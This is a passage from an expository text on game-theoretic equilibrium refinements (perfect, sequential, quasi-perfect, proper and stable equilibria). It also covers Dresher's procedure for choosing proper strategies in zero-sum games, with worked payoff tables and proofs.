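           ├── Enter ──── Incumbent
           │              ├── Yield ── (2, 2)
           │              └── Fight ── (0, 0)
           └── Blunder ── Incumbent
                          ├── Yield ── (−4, 0)
                          └── Fight ── (−4, 1)
```

A subgame begins after In. Enter strictly dominates Blunder there, and the incumbent's best reply to Enter is Yield, so only (Enter, Yield) is subgame perfect. Yet (Out, Fight) is normal-form perfect, because trembles over plans can make "In, then Blunder" three times as likely as "In, then Enter". Trembles at moves cannot produce this ratio, because an entrant that goes in by mistake has to slip a second time to blunder. If the first slip has probability $e$ and the second $\delta$, Enter has probability $e(1-\delta)$ and Blunder only $e\delta$.

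The next tree, a version of one of van Damme's examples, shows that an extensive-form perfect equilibrium can contain a weakly dominated plan:

```
Player 1
├── Hand over ─── Player 2
│                 ├── Right ── (1, 1)
│                 └── Wrong ── (0, 0)
└── Keep ──────── Player 1
                  ├── Right ── (1, 1)
                  └── Wrong ── (0, 0)
```

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose Wrong by mistake. Player 1 expects $1-e_2$ from handing over the move and $1-e_1$ from keeping it. Handing over is therefore the best choice if $e_1 > e_2$, and it stays best if this inequality holds as both probabilities go to zero. But the plan "Keep, then Right" gives player 1 a payoff of 1 whatever player 2 chooses, while handing over gives 0 if player 2 chooses Wrong. Handing over is therefore weakly dominated and cannot be normal-form perfect. As Blume and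 Meier put it, in the equilibrium where player 1 hands over the move, player 1 is more certain of player 2's play than of their own.

### Sequential and quasi-perfect equilibrium

Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium uses trembles only to form beliefs, which give a probability distribution over the points in each information set. The strategies must be optimal at every information set, given the beliefs there and the other players' strategies. The beliefs must also be *consistent*, which means that some sequence of fully mixed behaviour strategies converges to the equilibrium strategies and generates conditional probabilities that converge to the beliefs.

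Every extensive-form perfect equilibrium is sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect. Consistency is the least intuitive part of the definition of sequential equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg report that in 1987 David Kreps and Garey Ramey found a fatal flaw in the original justification for consistency, and that Kohlberg and Philip Reny later gave a more natural one.

Merely redrawing a decision in the game tree can change the game's sequential equilibria. If the entrant chooses among Out, Enter and Blunder in a single move, (Out, Fight) becomes sequential. Entry no longer begins a subgame, and fighting is optimal if the incumbent, after seeing that the entrant did not stay out, gives Blunder a probability of at least 2/3.

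Van Damme introduced quasi-perfect equilibrium in *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games* (1984). Players allow for slips by others, but assume that they themselves will make no mistakes from now on. To state this precisely, let $u_i^h(x,b_{-i})$ be player $i$'s expected payoff once play has reached information set $h$, if the player follows the plan $x$ from there and the others play $b_{-i}$. A fully mixed profile $b$ is *ε-quasi-perfect* if, for any two choices $c$ and $c'$ at any information set $h$ of any player $i$,

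$$\max_{x\text{ with }c\text{ at }h}u_i^h(x,b_{-i})<\max_{x\text{ with }c'\text{ at }h}u_i^h(x,b_{-i})\quad\text{implies}\quad b_i(c\mid h)\le\varepsilon.$$

A quasi-perfect equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. We take the maxima because the player is confident in their own later moves. For extensive-form perfection, we would instead compare the payoffs from choosing $c$ or $c'$ and then playing $b_i$, slips included. Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is sequential and normal-form perfect, so it contains no weakly dominated plans. In the last tree, player 1 expects 1 from keeping the move and $1-e_2$ from handing it over, so player 1 keeps the move.

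Mertens (1995) showed in *Two examples of strategic equilibrium* that the two concepts can even have no equilibrium in common. Hillas and Kohlberg describe such a game, in which two players agree on the right decision and vote on which of them should make it. If both name the same person, that person decides. If each names the other, the right decision follows automatically. If each names themselves, a fair coin settles who decides, and the person deciding never learns whether the coin or the vote selected them. The right decision gives both players a payoff of 10, while a wrong one gives 0 to the person who made it and 1 to the other.

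If players 1 and 2 would decide wrongly with probabilities $e_1$ and $e_2$, player 1 expects:

| | Player 2 votes for player 1 | Player 2 votes for player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Vote for player 1** | $10-10e_1$ | $10-5e_1-4.5e_2$ |
| **Vote for player 2** | $10$ | $10-9e_2$ |

If $e_1\ge e_2$, voting for player 2 is better for player 1 in both columns. One of the players must be at least as likely to slip as the other, so in every extensive-form perfect equilibrium at least one player votes for the other. If players ignore their own slips, they treat their own error probability as zero. Voting for oneself is then at least as good in both columns and better in the second, so in the only quasi-perfect equilibrium both players vote for themselves. Mertens thought this the more sensible answer and concluded that "by some irony of terminology" the quasi-concept was far superior to perfection.

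Blume and Meier object that ignoring one's own possible mistakes can also be foolish. Suppose a single player can take a payoff of 1 at once, or wait and then choose between 1 and 0. Waiting is quasi-perfect, since the player is sure of choosing 1 later. But waiting gains nothing, and if mistakes are possible, the player could end up with 0.

Under their alternative, *perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium*, players take their own future slips into account but treat them as infinitely less likely than slips by others. Formally, we fix the trembles that players attribute to others, let the trembles they attribute to themselves go to zero, and then let the trembles attributed to others go to zero. The player in the last example takes the 1 immediately, because nobody else's slips affect the comparison. In the tree with "Hand over", player 1 keeps the move, because player 1 treats player 2's slips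 as infinitely more likely than their own. Blume and Meier prove that such an equilibrium exists in every finite tree with perfect recall, and that it never uses a strategy that is weakly dominated in either the normal form or the agent normal form. Every such equilibrium is quasi-perfect, so in the voting game it cannot be extensive-form perfect.

These disagreements depend on ties between payoffs. If keeping the move and choosing Right gave player 1 a payoff of 1.01, handing over would not be an equilibrium, and if it gave 0.99, handing over would be the correct choice under every definition. Lawrence Blume and William Zame proved in 1994 that in any given tree the extensive-form perfect and sequential equilibria coincide for *generic* payoffs, meaning all payoffs outside a closed set of lower dimension. *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* (Pimienta and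 Shen, 2010) extends this result to quasi-perfect equilibria.

Their proof starts from the fact that a profile is sequential exactly when it is a limit of ε-quasi-perfect profiles of games with slightly different payoffs. Polynomial equations and inequalities define all the sets involved, so these sets can change abruptly only at exceptional payoffs. For all other payoffs, small adjustments add no equilibria. But ties are not always accidental, and in the voting game they arise because the players care about getting the right decision and not about who makes it.

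A sequential equilibrium can fail to be proper even when payoffs are generic. When the entrant chooses among Out, Enter and Blunder in one move, (Out, Fight) remains sequential but not proper if we change every payoff slightly.

### Why proper equilibria work in every tree

Van Damme's main theorem is that a proper equilibrium of a normal form induces a quasi-perfect equilibrium in every tree with that normal form. Kohlberg and Mertens independently proved a similar result for sequential equilibrium. The trees must have perfect recall.

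This is because, among plans that make the same early deviation, properness makes those that continue well infinitely more likely than those that continue badly. Take an ε-proper profile $s$ and an information set $h$ of player $i$, and suppose that no best continuation from $h$ begins with the choice $c$. Let $a$ be any plan that allows play to reach $h$ and chooses $c$ there. Replacing what $a$ prescribes from $h$ onwards with a best continuation gives a better plan, $a^*$.

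The two plans give the same payoff unless play reaches $h$. The other players' strategies are fully mixed, so play does reach $h$ with positive probability under either plan, and $a^*$ then does better. Hence $u_i(a,s_{-i})<u_i(a^*,s_{-i})$, and since $s$ is ε-proper,

$$s_i(a)\le\varepsilon\,s_i(a^*).$$

If the player has $M$ plans, at most $M$ of them lead to the same $a^*$. The plans that choose $c$ at $h$ therefore have at most $M\varepsilon$ times the total probability of all plans that can reach $h$. Given that play has reached $h$, the player then chooses $c$ with probability at most $M\varepsilon$. The behaviour strategies that correspond to $s$ form an $M\varepsilon$-quasi-perfect profile, and letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero proves the theorem. These conditional probabilities also determine behaviour at information sets that the player's own equilibrium plan avoids, where the limiting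 mixed strategy alone does not define it.

In the entry game, $a$ could be "In, then Blunder" and $a^*$ could be "In, then Enter". An incumbent that unexpectedly sees the entrant go in must therefore expect Enter.

The theorem answers part of Selten's case against the normal form by showing that a payoff table contains enough information to find equilibria that are sequential in every game tree the table could represent.

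The theorem also keeps Selten's assumption that a player who makes an unexpected move will play sensibly afterwards. Hillas and Kohlberg cite work by Drew Fudenberg, Kreps and David Levine, and by Reny, in which such a move may instead reveal that the player is irrational or has payoffs different from the model's. Any normal-form perfect equilibrium can then be self-enforcing, including (Out, Fight).

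The converse holds, so that properness amounts to quasi-perfection in every tree, if the same sequence of trembles supports the equilibrium in all the trees. Swinkels and colleagues state such an equivalence, and Hillas (1996) proves it under this condition in *On the Relation Between Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games*. He builds a tree from the trembles, in which each player first decides whether to use one of the strategies that are most likely under them. A player who declines then decides whether to use one of the next most likely, and so on. The trembles are quasi-perfect in this tree only if no strategy is better than one the player considers earlier, and this ordering makes them proper.

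If each tree may have its own trembles, the converse fails. Hillas's counterexample is this game:

| | V | Z | Y | W | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **C** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |

(A, V) is not proper. Against A, player 2 gets 1 from W or X and 0 from Y, so Y must be much less likely than either W or X. Player 1 prefers B to C if W is more likely than Y, and B to D if X is more likely than Y, so C and D must be much less likely than B. But player 2 then prefers Z to V.

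This argument needs both comparisons with Y, and no single tree guarantees both. For example, if player 2 first decides whether to play W and then chooses between X and Y, quasi-perfection makes Y much rarer than X. But if X is slightly better than W, choosing W is also a mistake, and it can have probability $\varepsilon^2$ while Y has probability $\varepsilon$. Quasi-perfection distinguishes the best continuation from the others but does not rank the others. Hillas shows that every tree with this normal form has a quasi-perfect equilibrium equivalent to (A, V).

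### Forward induction

Under backward induction, players expect sensible play in the future, whatever has happened so far. Under *forward induction*, they also interpret past moves as sensible where they can. Proper equilibrium does not guarantee forward induction. In the game with a safe payoff of 2, (Stay out, R) is proper, although player 1's only reason to enter would be to play U and get 4.

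Hillas and Kohlberg show that the two kinds of induction are closely related. Suppose that the redundant fourth strategy we added to this game earlier becomes a random device that player 1 can use after entering. It plays U with probability 1/4 and otherwise gives the payoffs from staying out. The subgame after entry is then:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |
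| **Device** | 2.5, 4 | 1.5, 3.75 |

The device strictly dominates D. Without D, player 2 always does better with L, and player 1's best reply is U. So (U, L) is the only equilibrium of the subgame, and player 1 enters by subgame perfection. Backward induction in this tree gives the answer that required forward induction in the original one.

One might therefore want a solution that satisfies backward induction and ignores redundant strategies. No rule that selects single equilibria can do both in every game. Kohlberg and Mertens's example gives player 1 a sure payoff of 1, or a version of Matching Pennies in which the winner gets 2 from the loser. Player 2 pays whatever player 1 receives. If player 1 can also enter and use a device that yields the sure payoff with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise plays the first side of the coin, subgame perfection requires player 2 to plan L with probability

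$$\frac{4-3\alpha}{8-4\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0 towards 1, this falls from 1/2 towards 1/4. The device is redundant for every value of $\alpha$, so a solution that does not depend on it must include all these plans.

### Stable sets and their price

Kohlberg and Mertens responded in 1986 by defining solutions as sets of equilibria. A closed set of equilibria is *strategically stable* if every perturbed game with small enough minimum probabilities has an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller closed set within it has this property.

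This definition eliminates the equilibria in which player 1 takes the safe payoff of 2. Suppose the minimum probability of entering with U is more than four times that of entering with D. Near these equilibria, player 1 enters with D only with its minimum probability, because D gives at most 1. Player 2 therefore gets more from L than from R, and plays R only with its minimum probability. Player 1 then does better by entering with U than by taking the safe payoff, so the perturbed game has no equilibrium near these equilibria.

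The first drawback of this approach is that a solution may no longer specify exactly what a player would do after an unexpected move. Hillas and Kohlberg think this is reasonable, because if player 1 is certain not to enter, nobody needs a precise view of what player 2 would have done. But they concede that they cannot fully explain what it means for a set to be the solution, particularly with more than two players.

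The 1986 definition also had faults, and Kohlberg and Mertens regarded it as a first attempt. Stable sets could be disconnected, and Faruk Gul found one that did not give the outcome of the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium. Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson's *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria* (2006) notes that a stable set need not contain a sequential equilibrium. Mertens fixed these faults with a definition based on all equilibria of all nearby perturbed games together. A stable set is the limit of a connected part of this collection that covers the perturbations in a way that continuous deformation cannot undo. His stable sets always contain a proper equilibrium, but the definition requires algebraic topology.

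Stability can still seem too permissive. Van Damme proposed in 1989 that if player 1 can stay out or enter a game with only one equilibrium that pays more than staying out, player 1 should enter and the players should play that equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss one of his examples, where staying out pays 2:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Enter, then U** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
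| **Enter, then D** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

Only (U, L) gives player 1 more than 2 after entry, but in some stable sets player 1 stays out. Hillas and Kohlberg defend these sets by arguing that player 1 may be unsure whether player 2 would choose L or C and stay out for that reason. Slightly different expectations could lead player 1 to enter with either U or D, so player 2 cannot infer from entry alone that U will follow.

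Mertens's other example from 1995 is harder to accept at first sight. Both players know all previous moves, and the game has a single subgame perfect equilibrium, but its only stable set also allows other outcomes. Hillas and Kohlberg reply that adding one redundant mixed strategy for each player produces a tree in which subgame perfection selects a different course of play, so anyone who thinks redundant strategies are irrelevant has to allow both. Mertens wrote in 1989 that he had begun this work as a sceptic and still had "some instinctive liking for the bruto Nash equilibrium" or a modest refinement such as normal-form perfection.

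## Which saddle points of a zero-sum game are perfect or proper?

In Kohlberg and Mertens's version of Matching Pennies, player 2 loses whatever player 1 gains. A two-player game like this is called *zero-sum* because the payoffs always add up to zero. The players have nothing to gain from coordinating, and each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. Equilibrium strategies can still differ in what they earn when the opponent makes a mistake, and a simple procedure finds the proper strategies.

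### Value and optimal strategies

A table for a zero-sum game needs only one number in each cell, $u(a,b)$, which is player 1's payoff when player 1 picks row $a$ and player 2 picks column $b$. Player 1 wants this number to be high and player 2 wants it to be low. A mixed strategy $x$ guarantees player 1 the lowest of its expected payoffs against the columns, and a *maximin strategy* is one with the highest guarantee. Similarly, player 2 can look for a strategy $y$ that keeps player 1's best possible payoff as low as possible. The *minimax theorem* states that these two amounts are equal:

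$$\max_x\min_b u(x,b)=\min_y\max_a u(a,y)=v.$$

The number $v$ is the *value* of the game, and a strategy is *optimal* if it guarantees $v$. According to *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, Émile Borel suspected that some games have no value even with mixed strategies, but John von Neumann proved otherwise in 1928.

Nash's later existence theorem gives a quick proof. Let $(x^*,y^*)$ be an equilibrium with payoff $w$ to player 1. Player 1 cannot gain by deviating, so $y^*$ holds player 1 to at most $w$. Player 2 cannot gain either, so $x^*$ guarantees player 1 at least $w$. Player 1 therefore cannot guarantee more than $w$, and player 2 cannot hold player 1 below $w$, so both sides of the equation equal $w$.

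An equilibrium of a zero-sum game is also called a *saddle point*, and the proof shows that its strategies are optimal. Conversely, any optimal strategies $x$ for player 1 and $y$ for player 2 form a saddle point. Since $x$ guarantees player 1 at least $v$ and $y$ limits player 1 to at most $v$, the payoff is exactly $v$ and neither player can improve on it. The players can therefore choose their optimal strategies separately. In the game with two meeting places, by contrast, two people who each pick a strategy from some equilibrium can still miss each other.

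Since any optimal strategy guarantees the value, it may seem that player 1 has no reason to prefer one to another. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, show why this is wrong. Bob hides a penny heads up or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses the side. Bob can also tease her by only pretending to hide a penny:

| | Heads up | Tails up | Tease |
|---|---|---|---|
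| **Guess heads** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Guess tails** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The value is 0, Bob's only optimal strategy is to tease, and every strategy of Alice's is optimal. But if Bob hides a penny by mistake, guessing heads may win Alice nothing, while guessing by coin toss wins her half a penny on average, whichever side he chose.

### Perfect saddle points

In the RAND memorandum *"Best" Strategies*, McKinsey (1950) looked for optimal strategies that "take advantage of the mistakes of one's opponent". He called a strategy "best" if it is optimal and no other strategy weakly dominates it. Here, strategies that are not weakly dominated are called admissible. An equilibrium of a two-player game is perfect exactly when both strategies are admissible, so the perfect saddle points are the pairs of McKinsey's best strategies. He defined these 25 years before Selten defined perfect equilibrium.

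Consider this game:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **M** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Player 2 can hold player 1's payoff to 0 by playing L, and player 1 never gets less than 0, so the value is 0. L is player 2's only optimal strategy, because if player 2 played C or R with positive probability, T would give player 1 a positive expected payoff. Every strategy of player 1 is optimal.

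A strategy that gives B positive probability is not admissible, because player 1 can move that probability to T and do better against both C and R. What remains is the mixtures of T and M. If player 1 plays T with probability $t$ and M otherwise, the payoffs against L, C and R are

$$0,\qquad 2-t,\qquad 1+2t.$$

Raising $t$ helps against R and hurts against C, so no mixture of T and M weakly dominates another. Each mixture, paired with L, is a perfect saddle point.

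McKinsey proved that every finite zero-sum game has a best strategy. The proof starts with all of player 1's optimal strategies, keeps those that do best against the first column, then keeps those of them that do best against the second column, and so on. A strategy that weakly dominated a survivor would also be optimal and would have to tie with it against every column, so it could not dominate it. The order of the columns is arbitrary, but it can change which strategies survive. In the game above, the order L, C, R leads to M and the order L, R, C leads to T, so the proof gives no basis for choosing among best strategies.

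The game has to be finite. In McKinsey's counterexample, player 1 names a positive integer $i$ and player 2 names 1 or 2. Player 1 gets 0 if player 2 names 1, and $1-1/i$ if player 2 names 2. Every strategy is optimal for player 1, but a larger integer always does better when player 2 names 2, so no strategy is best.

McKinsey also asked what the set of best strategies looks like in a finite game, and in particular whether it is closed and has flat sides. It does, because, as Fiestras-Janeiro, Borm and van Megen (1996), in *Protective Behavior in Games*, note, the perfect equilibria of a two-player game form a finite union of polytopes. (A polytope is a bounded flat-sided shape, such as a segment, polygon or pyramid.)

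### Dresher's procedure

Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, published a way to choose among the optimal strategies in *Games of Strategy* (1961). A player who already has the value secured should next maximise the guaranteed gain from the opponent's mistakes. For player 1, the procedure is as follows:

1. Find all of player 1's optimal strategies.
2. If they all give the same payoffs as each other against every remaining column, stop.
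3. Otherwise, set aside every column that yields exactly the value against all of them.
4. From the strategies found so far, keep those with the highest guaranteed payoff against the columns that remain. Treat this payoff as the new value and return to step 2.

Step 3 sets a column aside only if no surviving strategy earns more than the value against it. In the penny game, always guessing heads earns exactly the value against a penny hidden tails up, but that column stays because guessing tails earns more.

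The columns that remain after step 3 are player 2's mistakes. Any column used in some optimal strategy of player 2 yields exactly $v$ against every optimal strategy of player 1, because the columns in player 2's strategy yield $v$ on average and none yields less. Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley, and Gale and Sherman, proved the harder converse in separate papers. They showed that every column yielding exactly $v$ against all of player 1's optimal strategies is used in some optimal strategy of player 2. Hence, for each column that no optimal strategy of player 2 uses, player 1 has an optimal strategy that earns more than $v$ against it. Averaging these strategies gives player 1 an optimal strategy that earns more than $v$ against every one of these mistakes.

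Player 2 has an optimal strategy in each of the smaller games, so every round sets aside at least one column and the procedure must end. Dresher's version lists all the corners of the polytope of surviving strategies, which can take exponential time. Miltersen and Sørensen's version avoids listing them and runs in polynomial time.

In the game with rows T, M and B, the first round keeps every strategy of player 1 and sets L aside. The second round maximises the smaller of $2-t$ and $1+2t$. The payoff against C falls as $t$ rises and the payoff against R increases, so the best choice makes them equal:

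$$2-t=1+2t,\qquad t=\tfrac13.$$

Player 1 therefore plays T with probability 1/3 and M with probability 2/3, and gains 5/3 from either mistake. Playing T or M alone guarantees a gain of only 1. Giving B any probability would reduce the gain from both mistakes. Only one strategy is left, so the procedure stops.

Some games need more rounds. Suppose player 2 can also make a mistake K that pays player 1 1 whatever player 1 does. Player 1 can now guarantee at most 1 against C, R and K. Every mixture of T and M guarantees 1, and so do some strategies that occasionally play B. K yields 1 against all of these strategies, so the procedure sets it aside, and the third round selects (1/3, 2/3, 0) as before. If the procedure had stopped after the second round, it would have also selected weakly dominated strategies.

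### Why the procedure finds the proper equilibria

Van Damme proved that a pair of strategies in a finite zero-sum game is a proper equilibrium exactly when Dresher's procedure selects both of them. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees*, point out that the proper equilibria are therefore all the pairs of strategies from two polytopes, one for each player, so we can call a single strategy proper without mentioning the opponent's. In other games, as with the meeting places, we can generally call only a whole profile proper.

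The proof is short with lexicographic beliefs. If $(x,y)$ is proper, then some pair of full-support beliefs that respect preferences supports it. Player 2's first-level belief is $x$, so player 2 strictly prefers a column that gives player 1 less against $x$ to one that gives player 1 more. Player 1 must therefore consider the first column infinitely more likely than the second. Kambhampati calls such beliefs "strongly adversarial" because they rank possibilities by how bad each one is for the person who holds the beliefs.

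We now show that $x$ survives every round. It survives the first because it is optimal. Suppose it fails in a later round. Then its lowest payoff against the remaining columns is some number $m$, and another surviving strategy $x'$ guarantees more than $m$ against all of them. The two strategies get the same payoff against every column already set aside, which is why the procedure set those columns aside, so they tie at every level of player 1's belief that contains only such columns. At the first level where a remaining column appears, every remaining column must give $x$ exactly $m$, because columns that give $x$ lower payoffs come earlier in the belief. Against these columns $x'$ gets more than $m$, so $x'$ is lexicographically better than $x$. This is a contradiction, because $x$ is optimal for player 1's belief.

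For the other direction, a proper equilibrium $(x,y)$ exists by Myerson's theorem, and we have just shown that the procedure selects both strategies. Let $\bar x$ be any other strategy it selects for player 1. The procedure stops only when all surviving strategies have the same payoffs, so $\bar x$ and $x$ earn the same against every column. We can therefore put $\bar x$ at the front of player 2's belief, ahead of $x$ and the later levels, without changing how player 2 ranks the columns. Every row that $\bar x$ uses is optimal for player 1, so player 2's belief still respects player 1's preferences, and $(\bar x,y)$ is proper. Replacing $y$ in the same way shows that every pair the procedure selects is proper.

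We can check the theorem on the game with rows T, M and B. To support (1/3, 2/3, 0), player 1 can believe L at the first level, and at the second believe C with probability 2/3 and R with probability 1/3. The payoffs are:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 | 5/3 |
| **M** | 0 | 5/3 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 |

T and M tie at both levels, so player 1 is willing to mix them. Player 2's belief has (1/3, 2/3, 0) at the first level and B at the second. Under this belief, C and R each give player 2 an expected loss of 5/3 at the first level and 0 at the second, so player 1 may place them at the same level. L is better for player 2 than both, and player 1 considers it infinitely more likely. Both players' beliefs have full support and respect preferences.

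Suppose player 1 plays T with probability above 1/3 instead. C then gives player 1 less than R does, so it is the less harmful mistake for player 2, and player 1 must consider it infinitely more likely. But M earns 2 against C and T earns only 1, so player 1 should never play T. If the probability of T is below 1/3, R is the less harmful mistake. T earns 3 against R and M earns only 1, so player 1 should never play M. In both cases, player 1's strategy is not optimal given the belief it requires.

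### Openings and gifts

Proper play in zero-sum game trees can look strange at first. Miltersen and Sørensen describe a game in which player 1 chooses Up or Down, and player 2 sees the choice and replies. A correct reply gives player 1 a payoff of 0, while a mistake gives player 1 a payoff of 1 after Up and 2 after Down. Player 1's only proper strategy is to choose Up with probability 2/3 and Down with probability 1/3, even though Down offers the larger possible payoff. If player 2 would err after only one of the two moves, this mixture gives player 1 an expected payoff of 2/3, whichever move it is.

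Miltersen and Sørensen justify the mixture by imagining that player 2 decides before the game which position to study. If player 1 always chose Down, player 2 could study only the position that follows. They compare this to expert chess players, who vary their openings against other experts even though chess is a game of perfect information. Using the same method, they find that under proper play the first player in tic-tac-toe opens in the middle square with probability only 1/13. All nine openings lead to a draw against correct play, so the value alone doesn't favor any of them.

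Another of their games shows that properness is stricter than quasi-perfection in zero-sum game trees. Bob hides a penny and Alice guesses which side is up, as before but without the teasing. After hiding the penny, Bob may openly give Alice an extra penny before she guesses. The value is 1/2, and giving the present is always a mistake. In one quasi-perfect equilibrium, Alice tosses a coin if she gets no present but always guesses heads if she gets one. After a present, she then gets two pennies in total if Bob hid his heads up and one if he hid it tails up. In Dresher's second round, she maximises the smaller of these two amounts, so she tosses a coin after a present too and gets 1.5 on average in either case. Proper equilibrium requires her to assume that Bob, having just given away a penny by mistake, would still exploit any bias in her guess.

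### Protective strategies and the nucleolus

Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues arrive at the same strategies without using trembles or beliefs about the opponent. They adapt an idea that Salvador Barberà and Bhaskar Dutta introduced in 1982 for people who report their preferences to a collective decision procedure and want to protect themselves from the worst outcomes.

To compare two strategies, we first look at the lowest payoff of each, and the strategy with the higher one is better. If the lowest payoffs are equal, a strategy is better if the set of columns that produce its lowest payoff is strictly contained in the other's. If the sets are also equal, we repeat the comparison with the next-lowest payoff. A strategy is *protective* if no other strategy is better in this sense. Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues prove that in a finite zero-sum game the pairs of protective strategies are exactly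 the proper equilibria.

Two strategies may be impossible to compare, because neither set of columns contains the other. Consider their example:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Row 2** | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Playing row 1 with probability 1/4 gives payoffs of 1.75, 1.25 and 1.75 in the three columns. Playing it with probability 3/4 gives 1.25, 1.75 and 1.25. Both strategies have a lowest payoff of 1.25, but the first has it in column 2 and the second in columns 1 and 3. Their average gives 1.5 in every column, so its lowest payoff is higher than theirs. In general, if two strategies have the same lowest payoff but no column in common where it occurs, their average has a higher lowest payoff. If the sets of columns overlap, the average has its lowest payoff only in the overlap. Two strategies that we cannot compare are therefore never both protective.

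For the same reason, counting the columns with the lowest payoff instead of comparing the sets makes no difference. Counting them is equivalent to leximin, the rule that maximises the worst payoff, then the second worst, and so on.

The *nucleolus* comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what its members earn together. In any proposed division, a smaller group's surplus is what its members receive minus what they could earn on their own. The nucleolus is the division that makes the smallest surplus as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Jos Potters and Stef Tijs applied the idea to zero-sum games in *The Nucleolus of a Matrix Game and Other Nucleoli* (1992). For player 1, the columns replace the smaller groups, and the surplus for each column is the payoff against it minus the value of the game. They showed that the nucleolus of a zero-sum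 game consists of the pairs that Dresher's procedure selects, and hence of its proper equilibria.

Conversely, Potters and Tijs start from a cooperative game and construct a zero-sum game in which player 2's mixed strategies represent divisions of the group's earnings. Player 2's only proper strategy is the nucleolus of the cooperative game, a division whose definition does not involve opponents or mistakes.

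A third connection is with linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Such a problem and its dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value, can be written as a zero-sum game. *The concept of proper solution in linear programming* (2000) uses the proper equilibria of that game to choose among optimal solutions, and shows that these solutions are especially robust to small changes in the constraints' constants.

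### Where the equivalence stops

A protective player 1 guards against the columns that give him the lowest payoffs. Properness requires him to expect the mistakes that reduce player 2's payoff least. These are the same columns in a zero-sum game, because player 1 gains whatever player 2 loses.

Borm, Estévez-Fernández and Fiestras-Janeiro (2005), in *Competitive Environments and Protective Behaviour*, tested how far the equivalence extends. It holds in *unilaterally competitive* games, where a player who changes strategy alone gains exactly when the opponent loses, even if the amounts differ. It fails in a slightly larger class, in which each player's best replies are still exactly the replies that hurt the opponent most, but their inferior replies need not follow the same order. Their counterexample is this game:

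| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 4, 16 | 8, 8 | 2, 2 | 0, 32 |
| **M** | 8, 8 | 4, 16 | 1, 4 | 0, 32 |

Player 2 always does best with Z, and player 1 then gets 0 from either row. Among the other columns, Y gives player 1 the least, so the protective strategy is T, which earns 2 against Y where M earns 1. But Y is also player 2's worst mistake, since it gives player 2 at most 4, while W and X give at least 8. A player 1 who respects player 2's preferences therefore chooses between T and M by how they do against W and X. If player 1 played T more often than M, W would be the smaller mistake, and M is the better reply to W. If player 1 played M more often, X would be the smaller mistake, and T is the better reply to X. So in the only proper equilibrium, player 1 mixes T and M evenly.

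### An opponent with known habits

Even in a zero-sum game, a proper strategy is suited to one kind of opponent, whose mistakes give away as little as possible. In the game with rows T, M and B, suppose that player 2's mistakes are C with probability $c$ and R otherwise. T then gains $3-2c$ from a mistake on average and M gains $1+c$. The proper mixture gains 5/3 from either mistake, but it is a best reply only if $c$ is exactly 2/3. If player 2 is equally prone to both mistakes, T gains 2. A player 1 who has often seen player 2 make both mistakes about equally has good reason to play T, which is perfect but not proper. This is risky because player 2's habits may change, and T gains only 1 from C.

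Because mistakes are strictly ranked, this caution can mean giving up a large gain for a tiny one. Suppose we change the payoffs so that T earns 1 against C and 100 against R, while M earns 1.01 against C and 2 against R. The highest guaranteed gain is now 1.01, and only M achieves it, so M is player 1's only proper strategy, even though it earns 98 less than T against R and only 0.01 more against C. R is a worse mistake for player 2 than C, so player 1 has to treat it as infinitely less likely, even if experience suggests that it happens about as often.

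A player in a proper equilibrium also never gives up any of the guaranteed value to exploit an opponent's weakness. In the penny game without teasing or presents, Alice's only optimal strategy is to toss a coin, which wins her half a penny on average whatever Bob does. If Bob hides his penny heads up 60% of the time, she would win 0.6 of a penny on average by always guessing heads. But that strategy guarantees her nothing, so it is not part of any saddle point and no refinement of Nash equilibrium can select it.

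## How do the refinements choose among worst-case optimal decisions?

Zero-sum games can also describe a decision that involves no opponent. Suppose a person knows which states of the world are possible but not how likely they are. A common cautious rule, *maxmin*, is to choose the option with the highest worst-case payoff. We can model this as a game against an imaginary adversary, called Nature, who picks the state and tries to make the person's payoff as low as possible. If the person may randomise, the minimax theorem applies, and every maxmin choice forms a saddle point with some strategy of Nature's.

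Maxmin often leaves several options. Kambhampati (2024), in *Proper Robustness and the Efficiency of Monopoly Screening*, gives this example, where the rows are options and the columns are states:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **D** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **M** | 0 | 6 | 6 |

U and D both guarantee 1, so both are maxmin choices, even though U weakly dominates D. If D's payoff in state R were 5 instead of 3, neither would dominate the other. Kambhampati argues that someone cautious enough to reject M should still prefer U to D, because U guarantees 3 outside state L and D guarantees only 2.

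### Beliefs behind a cautious choice

In the 2026 version of this work, Kambhampati classifies options by the lexicographic beliefs that can support them. An option is

- *robust* if it is optimal under some LPS whose first level contains only the option's worst states,
- *perfectly robust* if some LPS of this kind also has full support, and
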